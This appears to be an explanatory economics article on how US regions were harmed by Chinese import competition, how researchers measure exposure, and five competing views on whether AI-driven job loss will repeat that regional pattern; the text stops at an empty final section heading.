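# What import competition shocks predict about regional harms from AI automation

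## What the China shock was and how regional exposure is measured

The China shock is the rise in Chinese imports from about 1991, fastest from 2000 to 2007, and its effects on the industries, workers and places that competed with them. In the United States, those effects were worst in places that made labor-intensive goods such as furniture, clothing and toys. Economists disagree about whether the episode can be used to predict what would follow an AI shock, meaning large-scale job loss caused by AI, though nobody knows how large that loss might be. Both sides rely on much the same estimates, most of which compare places that faced heavy import competition with places that faced little. The results therefore depend a good deal on how researchers measure each place's exposure.

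### Reform, trade law and the import surge

China entered the 1990s far below its potential. Between 1952 and 1978, mostly under Mao Zedong, it fell from 59th to 134th in the world in income per person. Deng Xiaoping's reforms then opened parts of the coast to foreign firms, but hardliners regained control of economic policy around the time of the Tiananmen Square crackdown in 1989. *The China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson 2016) notes that in June of that year the Wall Street Journal listed China among the countries it expected to grow slowly over the next 25 years. Because so few people foresaw China's growth, American firms and workers could hardly have prepared for the competition, which makes the episode useful to researchers.

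Deng toured southern China in 1992 to win support for opening the economy further, and the reformers prevailed. China had 20 special economic zones in 1991 and 150 in 2010. In these zones, foreign companies could import parts and export finished goods with little government interference. About 250 million people moved from farms to cities, and many took factory jobs.

China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001 changed how its industry worked. The government idled many state-owned manufacturers, which freed labor and capital for more productive private firms. It also dropped a rule that had forced many private firms to export through state intermediaries. Autor and colleagues cite an estimate that China's manufacturing exports in the 2000s would have been a third smaller had the rule stayed. Entry had little effect on the tariffs Chinese exporters paid, because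 Europe and the United States had given Chinese goods their ordinary low rates since the 1980s. In the United States, however, those goods had faced a yearly threat of high tariffs, which Congress ended by passing Permanent Normal Trade Relations (PNTR) in October 2000.

China's share of US purchases of manufactures rose from 0.7% in 1991 to only 2.0% in 2000, but it reached 7.9% by 2007 and then stabilized (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025, *Places versus people*). In 2007 dollars, yearly US imports from China grew from $26 billion in 1991 to $330 billion in 2007, while exports to China reached only $57 billion.

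*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) dates the surge's peak to around 2010. China's manufacturing exports grew more than 8 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's in both the 1990s and the 2000s, but slightly slower from 2010 to 2018. Researchers can therefore follow the affected places for almost a decade after the pressure stopped rising. Applying results from those later years to AI assumes that AI's effect on jobs would also level off, and nothing in the trade record supports that assumption.

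### Why economists expected little local harm

The textbook view was that trade with poor countries would lower the pay of less-educated workers in rich ones. But economists doubted that the harm would be large or that it would be concentrated in particular towns.

If imports close furniture factories around Hickory, North Carolina, the workers who lose their jobs look for work in other trades and cities. Their arrival slightly lowers pay for everyone with similar skills. Once workers have finished moving, a former furniture worker in Hickory is about as badly off as a service worker in Houston or Miami, and neither has lost very much. By this reasoning, trade should affect national wage levels but leave local employment rates, the share of working-age residents who have a job, about where they were.

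The evidence available around 2000 seemed to fit this view. Manufacturing's share of US nonfarm jobs had been falling since 1944, long before China became a major source of imports. Low-income countries supplied just 9% of US manufacturing imports in 1991, too little to explain much. Later research found that the Japanese export boom of 1975 to 1985 had no detectable effect on local employment rates, though the places it hit were richer and better educated than those that later faced competition from China.

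The Hickory story depends on workers moving between industries or cities, and earlier research had given reasons to doubt that they would. Studies from the 1990s had shown that workers who lost jobs in mass layoffs tended to earn permanently less, and work published in 2000 found that less-educated people seldom left a place after a downturn. Any forecast that AI's job losses would spread thinly across the country relies on the same assumption that workers will move.

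### From national imports to local exposure

To test whether harm stays local, researchers need a unit that matches a local labor market. States are too large and counties are too small, since many people live in one county and work in the next. Researchers usually use commuting zones, which are groups of counties within which most residents live and work. Tolbert and Sizer drew the zones from commuting records in the 1990 census, and 722 zones cover the mainland United States, including rural areas.

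The second ingredient is import penetration: imports from China as a share of everything the country buys of an industry's products. Total purchases equal what American producers ship, plus imports, minus exports. For an industry j, the rise in import penetration over a period is

ΔIPⱼ = (increase in US imports from China) ÷ (US shipments + imports − exports in a base year)

The base year is at or before the start of the period, so that a collapse of the American industry during the shock does not shrink the denominator and inflate the result. The result also depends on which spending the denominator covers. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) puts China's share at 4.6% in 2007 when the denominator is spending on all goods instead of manufactures alone.

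No agency records which towns lost sales to which Chinese shipments. Researchers instead assign each industry's national rise to places according to where the industry's workers were at the start. The trade exposure of a place i is

Exposureᵢ = Σⱼ sᵢⱼ × ΔIPⱼ

where sᵢⱼ is industry j's share of all jobs in the place and the sum runs over industries. Services face no Chinese imports in this calculation and add zero.

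Suppose that 20% of a place's jobs are in furniture, that import penetration in furniture rises by 30 points, and that no other local industry faces Chinese competition. The place's exposure is 0.20 × 30 = 6 points. That is almost as high as in the most exposed commuting zone in the country, which had an exposure of 6.10 on the map that Autor and colleagues drew for 2000 to 2012. The average rise over the same years, weighted by working-age population, was 0.89 points per decade.

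A second place that also has 20% of its jobs in manufacturing, but in an industry with no growth in Chinese imports, has zero exposure. Import growth often differs this sharply even between related industries. Within clothing, textiles and leather, import penetration rose by close to 100 points or more in women's non-athletic footwear between 1991 and 2007, but hardly changed in coated fabrics. Autor and colleagues found that the manufacturing share of local jobs explains less than a quarter of the variation in exposure. Most of the rest comes from differences in which goods places made. Their main estimates hold the manufacturing share constant, so that they compare places with similar shares and do not attribute the general decline of manufacturing to China.

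The most exposed zones are mainly in the Midwest outside the big cities and in the part of the Southeast north of the Deep South. Some large urban areas also rank high. In both the 1990s and the 2000s, San Jose and Providence were the most exposed of the 40 biggest zones, and Washington, New Orleans and Orlando were the least exposed.

Studies report exposure in different units, which matters when comparing their results. The 2013 paper measures exposure in dollars of imports per worker, which rose by $2,110 per decade in the median zone from 2000 to 2007. Later papers use points of import penetration. Many results are given per standard deviation of exposure, a typical gap between a place and the average place. One standard deviation was 0.84 points per decade for 2000 to 2007 and 0.59 for 2000 to 2012.

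### Isolating the supply from China

A simple comparison of exposure and job losses could mislead, because imports respond to events in the United States as well as in China. When Americans want more mobile phones, phone imports rise and American electronics makers may hire too, which makes the harm from imports look smaller than it is. The harm can also look larger than it is if an American industry fails for reasons unrelated to imports and imports then fill the gap.

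The standard remedy is an instrument, a variable that predicts a place's exposure but is otherwise unrelated to how its economy fares. Autor and his co-authors use the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries: Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland. They put this growth, industry by industry, into the exposure formula in place of US imports. They also use local job shares from ten years earlier, in case employers had already adjusted to the competition they expected. They then use the result to predict each zone's exposure to imports, and relate job losses only to the predicted part.

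If Chinese sofas gain market share in Germany, Japan and Australia at the same time as in the United States, the cause is most likely in China. *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science* (2026) describes this comparison across similar economies as what separates causes in China from causes in the United States.

The method requires that the other countries' imports from China be unrelated to anything else affecting the American industry. Autor and colleagues name three ways this could fail. Demand could rise in all rich countries at once, as it did for consumer electronics, in which case the estimates would understate the harm. American producers could become less competitive for reasons unrelated to China and lose sales to Chinese producers in both Europe and the United States. Or new technology could weaken labor-intensive industries throughout the rich world, leading these countries to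 import more from China.

They have a good answer to the first danger. A separate method, which cancels out demand by comparing Chinese and American exports to the same buyers, gives similar results. Their evidence against the other two is circumstantial, and they concede that they cannot rule out either one. Productivity in Chinese manufacturing grew by 8.0% a year from 1998 to 2007, against 3.9% in the United States, which points to China as the main source of change. The technology objection matters for a comparison with AI because, if it were right, some of the measured harm from trade would really be harm from automation. Related work by the same three economists makes that less likely, because they found little correlation between a zone's exposure to Chinese imports and its exposure to machines that replace routine tasks.

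*A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2024) describes two ways this kind of design can produce a sound estimate. The first assumes that import growth is as good as random across industries, so that chance decided whether China would excel at footwear or at coated fabrics. A place's exposure is then an average of random shocks, and places can differ in other ways without biasing the comparison. This approach requires many industries, and the 2013 study has 397 in manufacturing. It also requires researchers to hold the manufacturing share constant, because the shocks are random only within manufacturing and places with more factories are more exposed to them.

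The other route assumes that the job shares are as good as random, so that without Chinese imports, furniture towns would have followed the same path as everywhere else. This is much harder to believe. Autor and colleagues rely on the lottery argument, and cite the wide differences between industries in when and how strongly Chinese imports hit them.

One check is whether places that later faced Chinese imports were already losing factory jobs in the 1980s, which would mean that something other than Chinese imports was causing the losses. Most tests have found no such pattern, but *When Covariates Mask Pre-Trends* (2026) finds a flaw in them. They usually control for the manufacturing share in 1990, which partly reflects the 1980s decline that the test is meant to detect. The resulting distortion appears in every period examined and nearly vanishes when the share dates from 1980. Finding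 no earlier decline with 1990 controls is therefore less reassuring than it seemed.

### The tariff gap

A second method uses US tariff law instead of data on other countries' imports. Goods from non-market economies face a separate and much higher set of US tariffs, which Congress fixed in the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930. From 1980, presidents exempted China one year at a time, subject to approval by Congress. After Tiananmen, the renewal was contested every year. The House voted to end the exemption in 1990, 1991 and 1992, and it remained in place only because of the Senate.

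A tariff increase would have been costly for firms planning a factory or a supply contract. *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment* (Pierce and Schott, 2016) reports that in 1999 the ordinary tariff averaged 4% and the rate that would have replaced it averaged 37%. The toymaker Mattel told Congress that the risk might be small but that a 70% duty on toys would be catastrophic. PNTR removed the risk without changing the tariff charged on Chinese goods. American firms could now move production to China, and Chinese firms could invest in serving American buyers, without fear that a vote in Congress would wipe out the investment.

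The tariff gap, the difference between the two rates, averaged 33 percentage points across industries, with a standard deviation of 14. PNTR removed a larger threat of tariff increases in industries with wider gaps, so imports should have risen most there. Pierce and Schott compare employment in wide-gap and narrow-gap industries before and after the law.

The gap is useful evidence because 79% of its variation comes from the high rates, which lawmakers chose 70 years before PNTR, when they could not have known which industries would struggle in 2001. This reduces the concern that Congress set tariffs to shelter industries already in decline, in which case the gap would be a result of the decline, not a cause. Any protection in the modern ordinary rates works against the finding, because a higher ordinary rate makes the gap smaller.

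Even though the tariff gaps come from old tariffs, industries with wide gaps might share some other weakness that happened to surface after 2000. Pierce and Schott therefore ran the same comparison in the European Union, which had given China the equivalent of PNTR in 1980. If those industries were declining worldwide, the decline should have appeared there too, but Pierce and Schott found no link between the American tariff gap and European jobs.

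*Trade Liberalization and Mortality* (Pierce and Schott 2018) uses the gap in the same kind of formula to measure each county's exposure, with job shares from 1990. A county with a fifth of its jobs in industries that have the average 33-point gap, and the rest in services, has an exposure of 6.6 points, near the county average of 7.2. These points are not comparable with points of import penetration, because they measure the threat of higher tariffs that was removed rather than the imports that arrived.

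The two methods also cover different amounts of the China shock. The instrument is meant to capture everything that made Chinese producers more competitive, while the tariff gap captures the effect of one American law. Pierce and Schott cite an estimate that this law accounts for about a third of the growth in Chinese exports to the United States between 2000 and 2005. The methods have different weaknesses, so a result found with both is more believable than a result found with only one.

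### Relative effects and AI exposure

Both methods estimate a relative effect, which is the difference in outcomes between more and less exposed places. If a heavily exposed place loses three jobs per hundred adults and a lightly exposed place loses one, the relative effect is two jobs per hundred adults. This subtraction removes the common effect, which is whatever the shock did to all places alike, so relative effects cannot simply be added up into a national total.

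AI exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. Researchers can average it over a region's jobs, much as they average import penetration over its industries. Unlike import penetration, which measures goods that customers have already bought from foreign producers, AI exposure measures only what AI could do, so a high score is not a forecast that the job will disappear.

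## Five views on what the trade record implies for AI

Economists and commentators have drawn at least five different forecasts about AI from the China shock. They nearly all accept that import competition seriously harmed the most exposed places, but they disagree about why it was so harmful, and therefore about whether an AI shock would do the same. Some of the forecasts are compatible, since a country can gain jobs overall while particular towns lose them for decades.

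### AI will repeat the pattern

Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, expects AI to create a "wired belt" in the United States, comparable to the rust belt. *Fletcher's Digital Planet launches American AI Jobs Risk Index* estimates that 9.3 million American jobs are at risk within two to five years, with a range of 2.7 to 19.5 million depending on how quickly employers adopt AI. San Jose ranks as the most vulnerable place, and university towns such as Boulder and Ann Arbor also rank high.

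Chakravorti also expects a political reaction like the one that followed the factory closures, but stronger. In *The China shock hollowed out factory towns* (Angelo 2026), he says that displaced knowledge workers "know their congressman's phone number", write well and analyze data for a living.

Another version of the forecast places more emphasis on government inaction. In *Why AI Could Create More Places Like Youngstown, Ohio*, Jick and Usher (2026) treat Youngstown as a symbol of what can happen when America "stands idly by" during abrupt economic change. David Autor rejects the idea that AI will repeat the China shock, but he too criticizes the government's response. He told Mounk, in *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can’t Heal*, that the American political system "has learned nothing", and noted that Congress no longer funds Trade Adjustment Assistance, the one program it had for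 people who lost their jobs to trade.

Adam Ozimek, chief economist of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, disagrees with Chakravorti about AI. But he admitted on *China Shock vs the AI Shock* (2026), an episode of the podcast The New Bazaar, that he had not expected trade to leave so many low-skilled people out of work in particular regions. In *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (2026), Lichtenberg sees the same mistake in the belief that workers will naturally move up to higher-level skills once machines take over routine work.

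Put together, the case has four premises:

1. When a place loses the work it depends on, the damage lasts for decades, because few displaced workers move away or find comparable jobs nearby.
2. AI will displace knowledge workers, who cluster in certain cities and university towns.
3. Government will do as little for those places as it did for factory towns.
4. Economists who expect a smooth adjustment are relying on the same assumption that failed them in the 1990s.

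The claim about clustering looks the weakest. Chakravorti's index puts 9.9% of San Jose's jobs at risk, compared with an average of about 6%. The gap between the places most exposed to Chinese imports and the average place was much larger. The index also leaves out jobs that AI might create, because good data are lacking. The economists' past mistake is a reason to distrust confident forecasts in general, including pessimistic ones.

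Some writers discuss AI and the China shock together without making this forecast. *The China Shock in the AI Era* (Huang 2026) warns that two current forces, AI and China's dominance in manufacturing, could create new economic imbalances. Autor and his co-author Gordon Hanson also use "China shock 2.0" to mean Chinese competition in advanced industries.

### The pattern will recur, but the gains will be substantial

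Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, accepts most of the parallel and finds it reassuring. He writes in Apollo's *Is AI the New China Shock?* (2026) that AI is "following the same playbook", except that it hits office work instead of factory work. His argument goes like this:

1. Chinese imports hit American manufacturing hard after 2001, but national unemployment stayed low because service industries, exporters and growing businesses absorbed much of the blow.
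2. Cheap Chinese parts and materials helped other American firms to grow and hire.
3. AI is already raising productivity and helping people to start businesses, so it will have similar benefits.
4. New kinds of work replace old ones. By Slok's count, half of the job growth since 1980 came in occupations that did not exist in that year.

He concludes that AI will create opportunities that "more than replace jobs lost today".

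Rogelberg (2026), in *‘The gains will be substantial’*, describes a mechanism that Slok has used to explain how automation can add jobs even in the occupation it affects. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that coal consumption rose after steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for the cheaper power. Similarly, the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in the past decade, even though AI now does parts of the work of medical imaging.

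The mechanism depends on how strongly customers respond to lower costs. If AI halves the labor that each scan requires, hospitals must order more than twice as many scans before they need more radiologists. Demand may well grow that much in some occupations, but there is no general reason to expect it in all of them.

A bigger limitation for regional analysis is that Slok's evidence is national. National unemployment can be low even when some towns are ruined, partly because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. His argument doesn't imply that the new jobs will appear where the old ones disappeared, or that they will go to the people who lost the old ones.

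Franz (2026), in *Is AI the new China Shock?*, comes closer to predicting both outcomes. An economist at the investment firm Capital Group, he credits the China shock with "enormous wealth creation" but also blames it for displaced workers, "hollowed-out communities" and a populist backlash that took two decades to arrive. He suspects that AI may spread faster than Chinese industry did because it does not require hundreds of millions of people to move from farms to cities. He thinks the harm could be severe if AI mainly replaces cognitive labor, and less severe if AI mainly assists it.

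### AI will do less damage to regions

Ozimek and his colleagues Jason Harrison and Nathan Goldschlag make the most detailed argument against a repeat in *AI versus the China Shock*, which the Economic Innovation Group published in June 2026. The paper accepts the evidence of lasting harm from trade but argues that people have drawn too broad a lesson from it. The China shock, they say, hurt certain kinds of people in certain kinds of places, so the question for AI is whether it threatens similar people and places.

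Their reasoning has five steps:

1. In the industries that Chinese imports hit hardest, the lowest-paid workers suffered lasting losses of earnings, while the best-paid third lost almost nothing.
2. Places with few educated residents struggled, while well-educated places adapted. Educated residents start businesses and find new uses for idle workers and buildings.
3. Concentration made things worse. A local economy can absorb a few layoffs, but mass layoffs reduce spending in local shops and restaurants, which then lay off workers too.
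4. AI exposure is highest among well-educated, well-paid workers, and it varies little across the country. The ten most exposed commuting zones have only about 1.2 times the average exposure, against 5.8 times for the China shock.
5. The qualities that helped educated workers and places through the China shock will help them through an AI shock.

Ozimek points to Raleigh and San Jose, which faced heavy import competition and, he says, "did just fine". He sees San Jose as a city that has already shown it can recover, while Chakravorti ranks it as the place most at risk from AI. Both could be right if San Jose loses many jobs and then replaces them.

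Cardiff Garcia, who hosts The New Bazaar and also works for the group, objected to Ozimek that educated workers got through earlier shocks, but AI threatens their jobs in particular. Ozimek replied that they also fared better than less educated workers in the Great Recession and the decline of coal mining, and that the most educated third of the workforce has almost always had lower unemployment than the least educated third since 1940. He said educated workers have better second and third options, so they can take a slightly worse job where others end up with no job.

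This is good evidence that educated workers usually cope well, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because none of those episodes made educated workers' skills cheaper to replace. A well-paid manager at a furniture company could leave for another industry that still needed managers. If AI reduces the need for managers in most industries at once, that manager will have fewer jobs to move to.

### AI will do a different kind of harm

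Autor, whose research with Hanson and David Dorn established much of the trade record, has said that AI "will not be, in any sense, a repeat of the China trade shock". He does see one similarity, which is that both are big changes that can happen quickly. In January 2026 the magazine Noema published an interview with him by its editor, Nathan Gardels, in *How The ‘AI Job Shock’ Will Differ From The ‘China Trade Shock’*, and there Autor named three differences:

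1. The China shock was local, while AI's effects will be much more diffuse. The country has already lost millions of clerical jobs without anyone speaking of a "clerical shock", Autor says, because "there is no clerical capital of America".
2. The China shock wiped out entire industries at once. AI will change jobs and tasks, and will open some lines of work while closing others, but it "will not put industries out of business".
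3. For most American firms, the China shock meant that a competitor suddenly charged less than they could afford to. Many firms will instead experience AI as a gain in productivity, since they can produce the same things with fewer inputs.

Autor does not take this as good news for workers. A firm can profit from AI and still lay people off. In October 2026 he told Lichtenberg that he worried less about a large net loss of jobs than about AI closing off some specialties while opening others. He said that people who lose the old careers will seldom be able to move into the new ones.

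He also thinks AI exposure is a poor predictor of which workers will lose. He told Mounk that ride-hailing apps removed the need to know a city's streets, so many more people could become drivers and existing drivers faced unwelcome competition. In accounting, by contrast, computers took over the bookkeeping and left people with more demanding work in planning and forecasting. Both occupations were highly exposed to technology, but only experienced drivers lost their advantage.

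The Economic Innovation Group agrees with Autor that AI's effects will be geographically diffuse. But it expects displaced educated workers to find good alternatives, whereas Autor expects many of them to lose the value of expertise that took years to build. He doubts that money could fully make up for this loss, because it would not restore their self-esteem or sense of purpose.

If Autor is right, researchers could also have trouble detecting the harm. Comparisons between regions would largely miss a loss that fell equally on clerks, translators or programmers everywhere. Studies could therefore find that the most AI-exposed regions do no worse than others even if AI caused a great deal of hardship.

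### Economists misread the trade record

James Heckman, a Nobel laureate at the University of Chicago, and Hanming Fang of the University of Pennsylvania object to what people have concluded from the trade evidence. Pethokoukis (2025), in *Expect an AI Shock to Change the Job Market, Not Destroy It*, summarizes the case they made in the Wall Street Journal:

1. Communities that faced heavy import competition did lose many factory jobs, and most displaced workers stayed where they were.
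2. Other regions gained jobs, so trade mostly moved employment around the country instead of reducing the total.
3. Consumers gained substantially from Chinese imports.
4. Automation, not trade, caused most of the loss of manufacturing jobs.

They conclude that "treating the China shock as a verdict on national employment is a mistake" and that tariffs are a costly response to a misdiagnosed problem.

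Pethokoukis, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, extends the argument to AI. He expects some jobs to disappear and others to change, and warns that people will be able to find examples to support whatever conclusion they prefer. He cites Walmart, which has built highly automated warehouses near Dallas but expects its total payroll to stay about the same. One growing company's plans are weak evidence about the whole labor market, because the company can keep its payroll steady while taking sales and jobs from its competitors.

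Heckman and Fang's objection weakens national forecasts more than regional ones. They grant that the exposed communities suffered, which is all Chakravorti needs from the trade record. Their warning against inferring a national total from regional losses would apply equally to regional studies of AI.

Their claim about automation is less reassuring. If machines caused most of the factory job losses, then automation has recently been worse for the country than trade, and AI is a form of automation. Someone who accepts the claim has less reason to study the China shock as a guide to AI, but more reason to study how industrial robots affected the towns that adopted them.

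Truth on the Market's *AI’s Labor Impact Will Emerge from the Institutions That Govern Its Use* (2025) also argues that people misunderstand the China shock, but for a different reason. It attributes the damage to institutions that failed to adapt to a sudden change in trade, and predicts that AI will have similar effects only "if we repeat the same institutional failures". Jick and Usher's warning about standing idly by makes much the same argument, so the two pieces differ mostly in how much confidence they express that the country will do better.

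### A shock too large to compare

The Economic Innovation Group concedes that its comparison would fail in an extreme case, and it considers two ways AI could do much more harm than it expects. AI might arrive much faster than Chinese imports did, since replacing someone who works on a laptop could be as simple as installing an AI agent, or it might displace far more people. On the group's broadest definition, 27% of workers are highly exposed to AI, compared with 5% for the China shock.

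The group thinks a combination of the two is unlikely. Replacing millions of workers would take a huge number of data centers, which are slow to build and already face local opposition. The group also argues that a nationwide shock would be easier to counter in one respect. The Federal Reserve sets interest rates for the whole country, so it can respond when spending falls everywhere but can do little for a single town that loses its factories. AI capable of so much work would also bring rapid economic growth, which would make it easier to create other jobs and pay for help.

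Still, the group admits that an AI shock large enough to "upend the labor market overnight" would have no precedent, and that comparing it with the China shock or any other historical shock would be "pointless". This limits how reassuring its argument can be, because the people most worried about AI often have this case in mind. For such a shock, the group's optimism rests on economic growth and good policy, not on the trade record. The group also doesn't say how fast the shock would have to be, or how many jobs would have to be lost, before the comparison stops working. Chakravorti and Slok reason from the China shock too, so their arguments have the same limit.

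### The factual questions behind the disagreement

The five views part on these questions of fact:

1. How long did the losses from trade last, and who bore them? Chakravorti's forecast requires lasting damage. The Economic Innovation Group needs that damage to have fallen mainly on less-educated people and places.
2. Why did so few displaced workers move away? If a lack of education held them back, AI-exposed workers should find it easier to leave. Ties to family and home could hold back anyone.
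3. Did the deaths, family breakdown and political anger that followed trade shocks come from job loss in general, or from the collapse of a town's main industry? Autor expects AI to leave industries standing.
4. Did coal's decline and industrial robots do similar harm? Robots are an especially useful test of Autor's distinction, because they too made firms more productive.
5. How unevenly does AI exposure fall across regions, and how well does it predict job loss? Chakravorti and the Economic Innovation Group give conflicting accounts of the geography, and Autor doubts that exposure predicts much.
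6. Did other regions gain as many jobs as the exposed places lost, and did the benefits of cheap imports reach those places? Slok, Heckman and Fang stress the national gains, but residents of a declining town may have seen little of them.
7. How quickly will employers replace workers with AI? Autor thinks that a labor market can handle a change over ten years that would be much harder to absorb overnight.
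8. Could better policy have prevented much of the damage from trade? If it could not, then the hope that institutions will do better this time has little behind it.

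## Job losses and recovery in trade-exposed places

By 2019, trade-exposed places had gained more jobs than they had lost, relative to less exposed places. But the share of residents with a job had probably not recovered, the new jobs paid less than the old ones, and few went to former factory workers.

### The first decade of losses

A 2013 paper by Autor and colleagues started the debate. They compared commuting zones between 1990 and 2007 and found that each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade lowered a zone's employment rate by 0.77 percentage points. For 2000 to 2007, $1,000 per worker is roughly the difference in exposure between zones at the 25th and 75th percentiles.

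About three-quarters of the decline came from manufacturing. Other local employers did not make up for those losses and may have cut a few jobs too. Unemployment, the measure Slok relies on, accounted for only a quarter of the rise in joblessness, because the rest of the people without jobs were not looking for work.

The employment rate fell by 1.11 points among people who had never attended college and by 0.42 points among people who had. People without any college lost almost as much employment outside manufacturing as inside it. Autor and colleagues suggest that when factories decline, local demand falls for services such as transport, construction and retail, which employ many workers with less education. The Economic Innovation Group relies on the same mechanism when it argues that concentrated layoffs do more damage than scattered ones.

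Average weekly pay fell by about 0.8% for each $1,000 of imports. The true effect was probably larger. If low earners were most likely to lose their jobs, their absence raised the average pay of those still working.

The data available in 2013 ended while imports were still surging, so researchers could not tell whether these losses were temporary. Autor and colleagues later extended the comparison to 2019 and found no recovery in the employment rate, nine years after the surge had peaked. Manufacturing job losses kept growing until about 2015. The estimated share of the manufacturing loss that turned into a lower overall employment rate was 97% using job counts and 74% using household surveys.

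### Why jobs recovered but the employment rate did not

These studies compared snapshots of places, so they could not show whether someone working in Hickory in 2019 was a former furniture worker or had been in primary school when the factory closed. In *Places versus people*, Autor and colleagues, now including Maggie Jones and Bradley Setzler, linked employers' payroll records to census and tax data to follow individuals from job to job. The records cover 43 states from 2000 to 2019. The states left out had about 8% of the country's manufacturing jobs.

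For a place one standard deviation more exposed than average, they estimate these changes relative to the average place:

| Outcome | 2000 to 2010 | 2000 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs, as a share of the working-age population in 2000 | −0.8 points | −1.4 points |
| Other jobs, as a share of the same population | +0.5 points | +3.5 points |
| All jobs, as a share of the same population | −0.3 points | +2.1 points |
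| Employment rate | −1.4 points | −1.0 points |

Manufacturing employed 10.6% of working-age adults in 2000, so a loss of 1.4 percentage points is about 13% of factory jobs. These losses kept growing, but job growth outside manufacturing offset only about 60% of them in the first decade and later exceeded them. Most of the rapid growth came after 2014, more than a decade after China joined the WTO.

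Total jobs and the employment rate moved in opposite directions because the study divides them by different populations. It divides job gains by a place's working-age population in 2000, but calculates the employment rate using the current working-age population.

Suppose a place had 100,000 working-age residents in 2000, of whom 75,000 worked, and that neither number would have changed with average exposure. With exposure one standard deviation higher, it loses 1,400 manufacturing jobs and gains 3,500 other jobs, so 77,100 people work. If its working-age population also grows to 104,200, its employment rate falls from 75% to 74% despite the net gain of 2,100 jobs.

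The growth in this example is realistic. Autor and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised the working-age population by 3% to 5% by 2019, depending on which earlier population trends they control for. Few workers left exposed places, and many newcomers found their first jobs there.

The fall in manufacturing jobs is well established, but some of the other estimates are less certain. The employment rate fell by an estimated 0.98 points by 2019, with a standard error of 0.59, so the 95% range runs from a loss of about 2.1 points to a gain of 0.2. The rise in total jobs is barely distinguishable from zero. The 2021 study, which controls for more local characteristics, found a clearer fall in the employment rate but no comparable growth in jobs outside manufacturing. Together, the two studies give better evidence that the employment rate stayed low than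 that the number of jobs fully recovered.

Both results are also averages over very different places. Autor and colleagues (2021) found that employment losses were very persistent in less-educated commuting zones, while better-educated zones eventually more than made up for theirs. That supports the Economic Innovation Group's claim about educated places. But 33 of the 38 most exposed zones had a college-educated share below 20%, compared with 23.4% in the median zone.

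San Jose, which Ozimek cites as a success, was exposed to import competition and well educated. The 2025 study leaves it out because its growth in well-paid work outside manufacturing was so unusual that it would have distorted the results. San Jose did recover, but it is a poor guide to what happened in a typical exposed place.

### Who took the new jobs, and why they paid less

Few factory workers moved into other local industries, though economists had expected them to. Of the 3.5 points of growth outside manufacturing, Autor and colleagues attribute 2.4 to people who were under 18 in 2000 and 1.1 to adults who had no recorded job that year. Workers moving from manufacturing contributed 0.2 points, or about 6% of the total. Other movements, such as retirements and moves between zones, nearly canceled out. The newcomers included many women, college graduates, Hispanic Americans and immigrants.

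Young people also account for more than half of the decline in manufacturing jobs. Some of them would have taken factory jobs after leaving school if they had lived in a less exposed place. Much of the long-run decline therefore happened without layoffs, as older workers left and employers hired fewer young ones, so a count of layoffs would have missed it.

Health care and education accounted for 1.6 of the 3.5 points of growth, retail for 0.8, and leisure and hospitality for 0.5. Autor and colleagues divided jobs into thirds by pay, using the national earnings distribution in 2000. More than 80% of the lost manufacturing jobs were in the middle or top third. Of the jobs gained in other sectors, 44% were in the bottom third and 20% in the top.

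Pay fell because the new jobs were mostly in industries that pay less for similar workers. Economists call these pay differences between industries wage premiums. In 2000, 84% of manufacturing workers were in industries with above-average premiums, compared with 39% of other workers. More than three-quarters of the new jobs were in industries with below-average premiums. A less-educated workforce cannot explain the drop in pay, because the share of graduates rose.

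People without a degree had been unusually likely to earn high pay in manufacturing. About 40% of those in manufacturing were in the top third of earners, compared with 23% of those in other sectors. By 2019, one standard deviation more exposure to import competition had reduced the number of top-third jobs held by people without a degree by 0.8% of the initial population, and increased the number held by graduates by 0.9%.

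Places that lost their main source of outside income surprisingly added many jobs in shops, schools and clinics. Autor and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Former factory workers stayed and grew old, and their Social Security and Medicare benefits brought federal money into the area. That money paid for health care, which drew in younger workers, whose children needed schools. Services also need more workers than factories do for each dollar of output, so employment could grow even where incomes did not. If this explanation is right, the recovery depended partly on taxpayers elsewhere. Autor and colleagues have not tested it, but it fits the industries and age groups that grew.

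### What happened to the factory workers

Autor and colleagues followed incumbent workers, meaning everyone already employed in manufacturing in 2000, wherever they went within the 43 states. Each additional standard deviation of exposure to import competition had lowered their employment rate by almost one percentage point by 2010, but most of that gap had closed by 2019.

For every 100 incumbents still of working age in 2019, exposure reduced the number working in local manufacturing by 1.2 and the number working in another commuting zone by 1.6. It increased the number in other local work by 2.5, so about 0.3 fewer had any job at all.

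Outcomes depended heavily on workers' initial earnings. Employment fell sharply among workers in the bottom third of earnings, mainly because fewer of them rose into top-third jobs. Workers in the middle third also lost employment and became more likely to drop into the bottom third. Even those who kept a manufacturing job in the same zone were less likely to move up. The top third lost jobs during the first decade but had regained nearly all of them by 2019.

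The small employment gap in 2019 probably overstates the workers' recovery, because the calculation drops people once they turn 65. Someone who was 50 in 2000, lost a factory job soon afterward and never worked again is missing from the 2019 figures. In the working-paper version, Autor and colleagues conclude that incumbents did not fully recover their lost earnings, though most stayed in the labor market.

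*Trade Adjustment* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2014) tracked people who had worked in manufacturing in 1991 and compared their total earnings from 1992 to 2007 by industry instead of by place. Workers whose industries later faced fast import growth earned less over those 16 years, spent less time with their original employers, and were more likely to end up on public disability benefits.

According to *Trade Adjustment*, low-paid workers did badly partly because they mostly moved to other manufacturing industries, where they often faced competition from Chinese imports again. High-paid workers changed employers with minimal earnings losses, and those who did were more likely to leave manufacturing.

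The Economic Innovation Group sees this as a reason for optimism about AI, but well-paid workers could end up in the same position as the low-paid factory workers. An insurance analyst who loses a job to AI and retrains as a paralegal might soon lose that job to AI too.

### How many jobs trade cost

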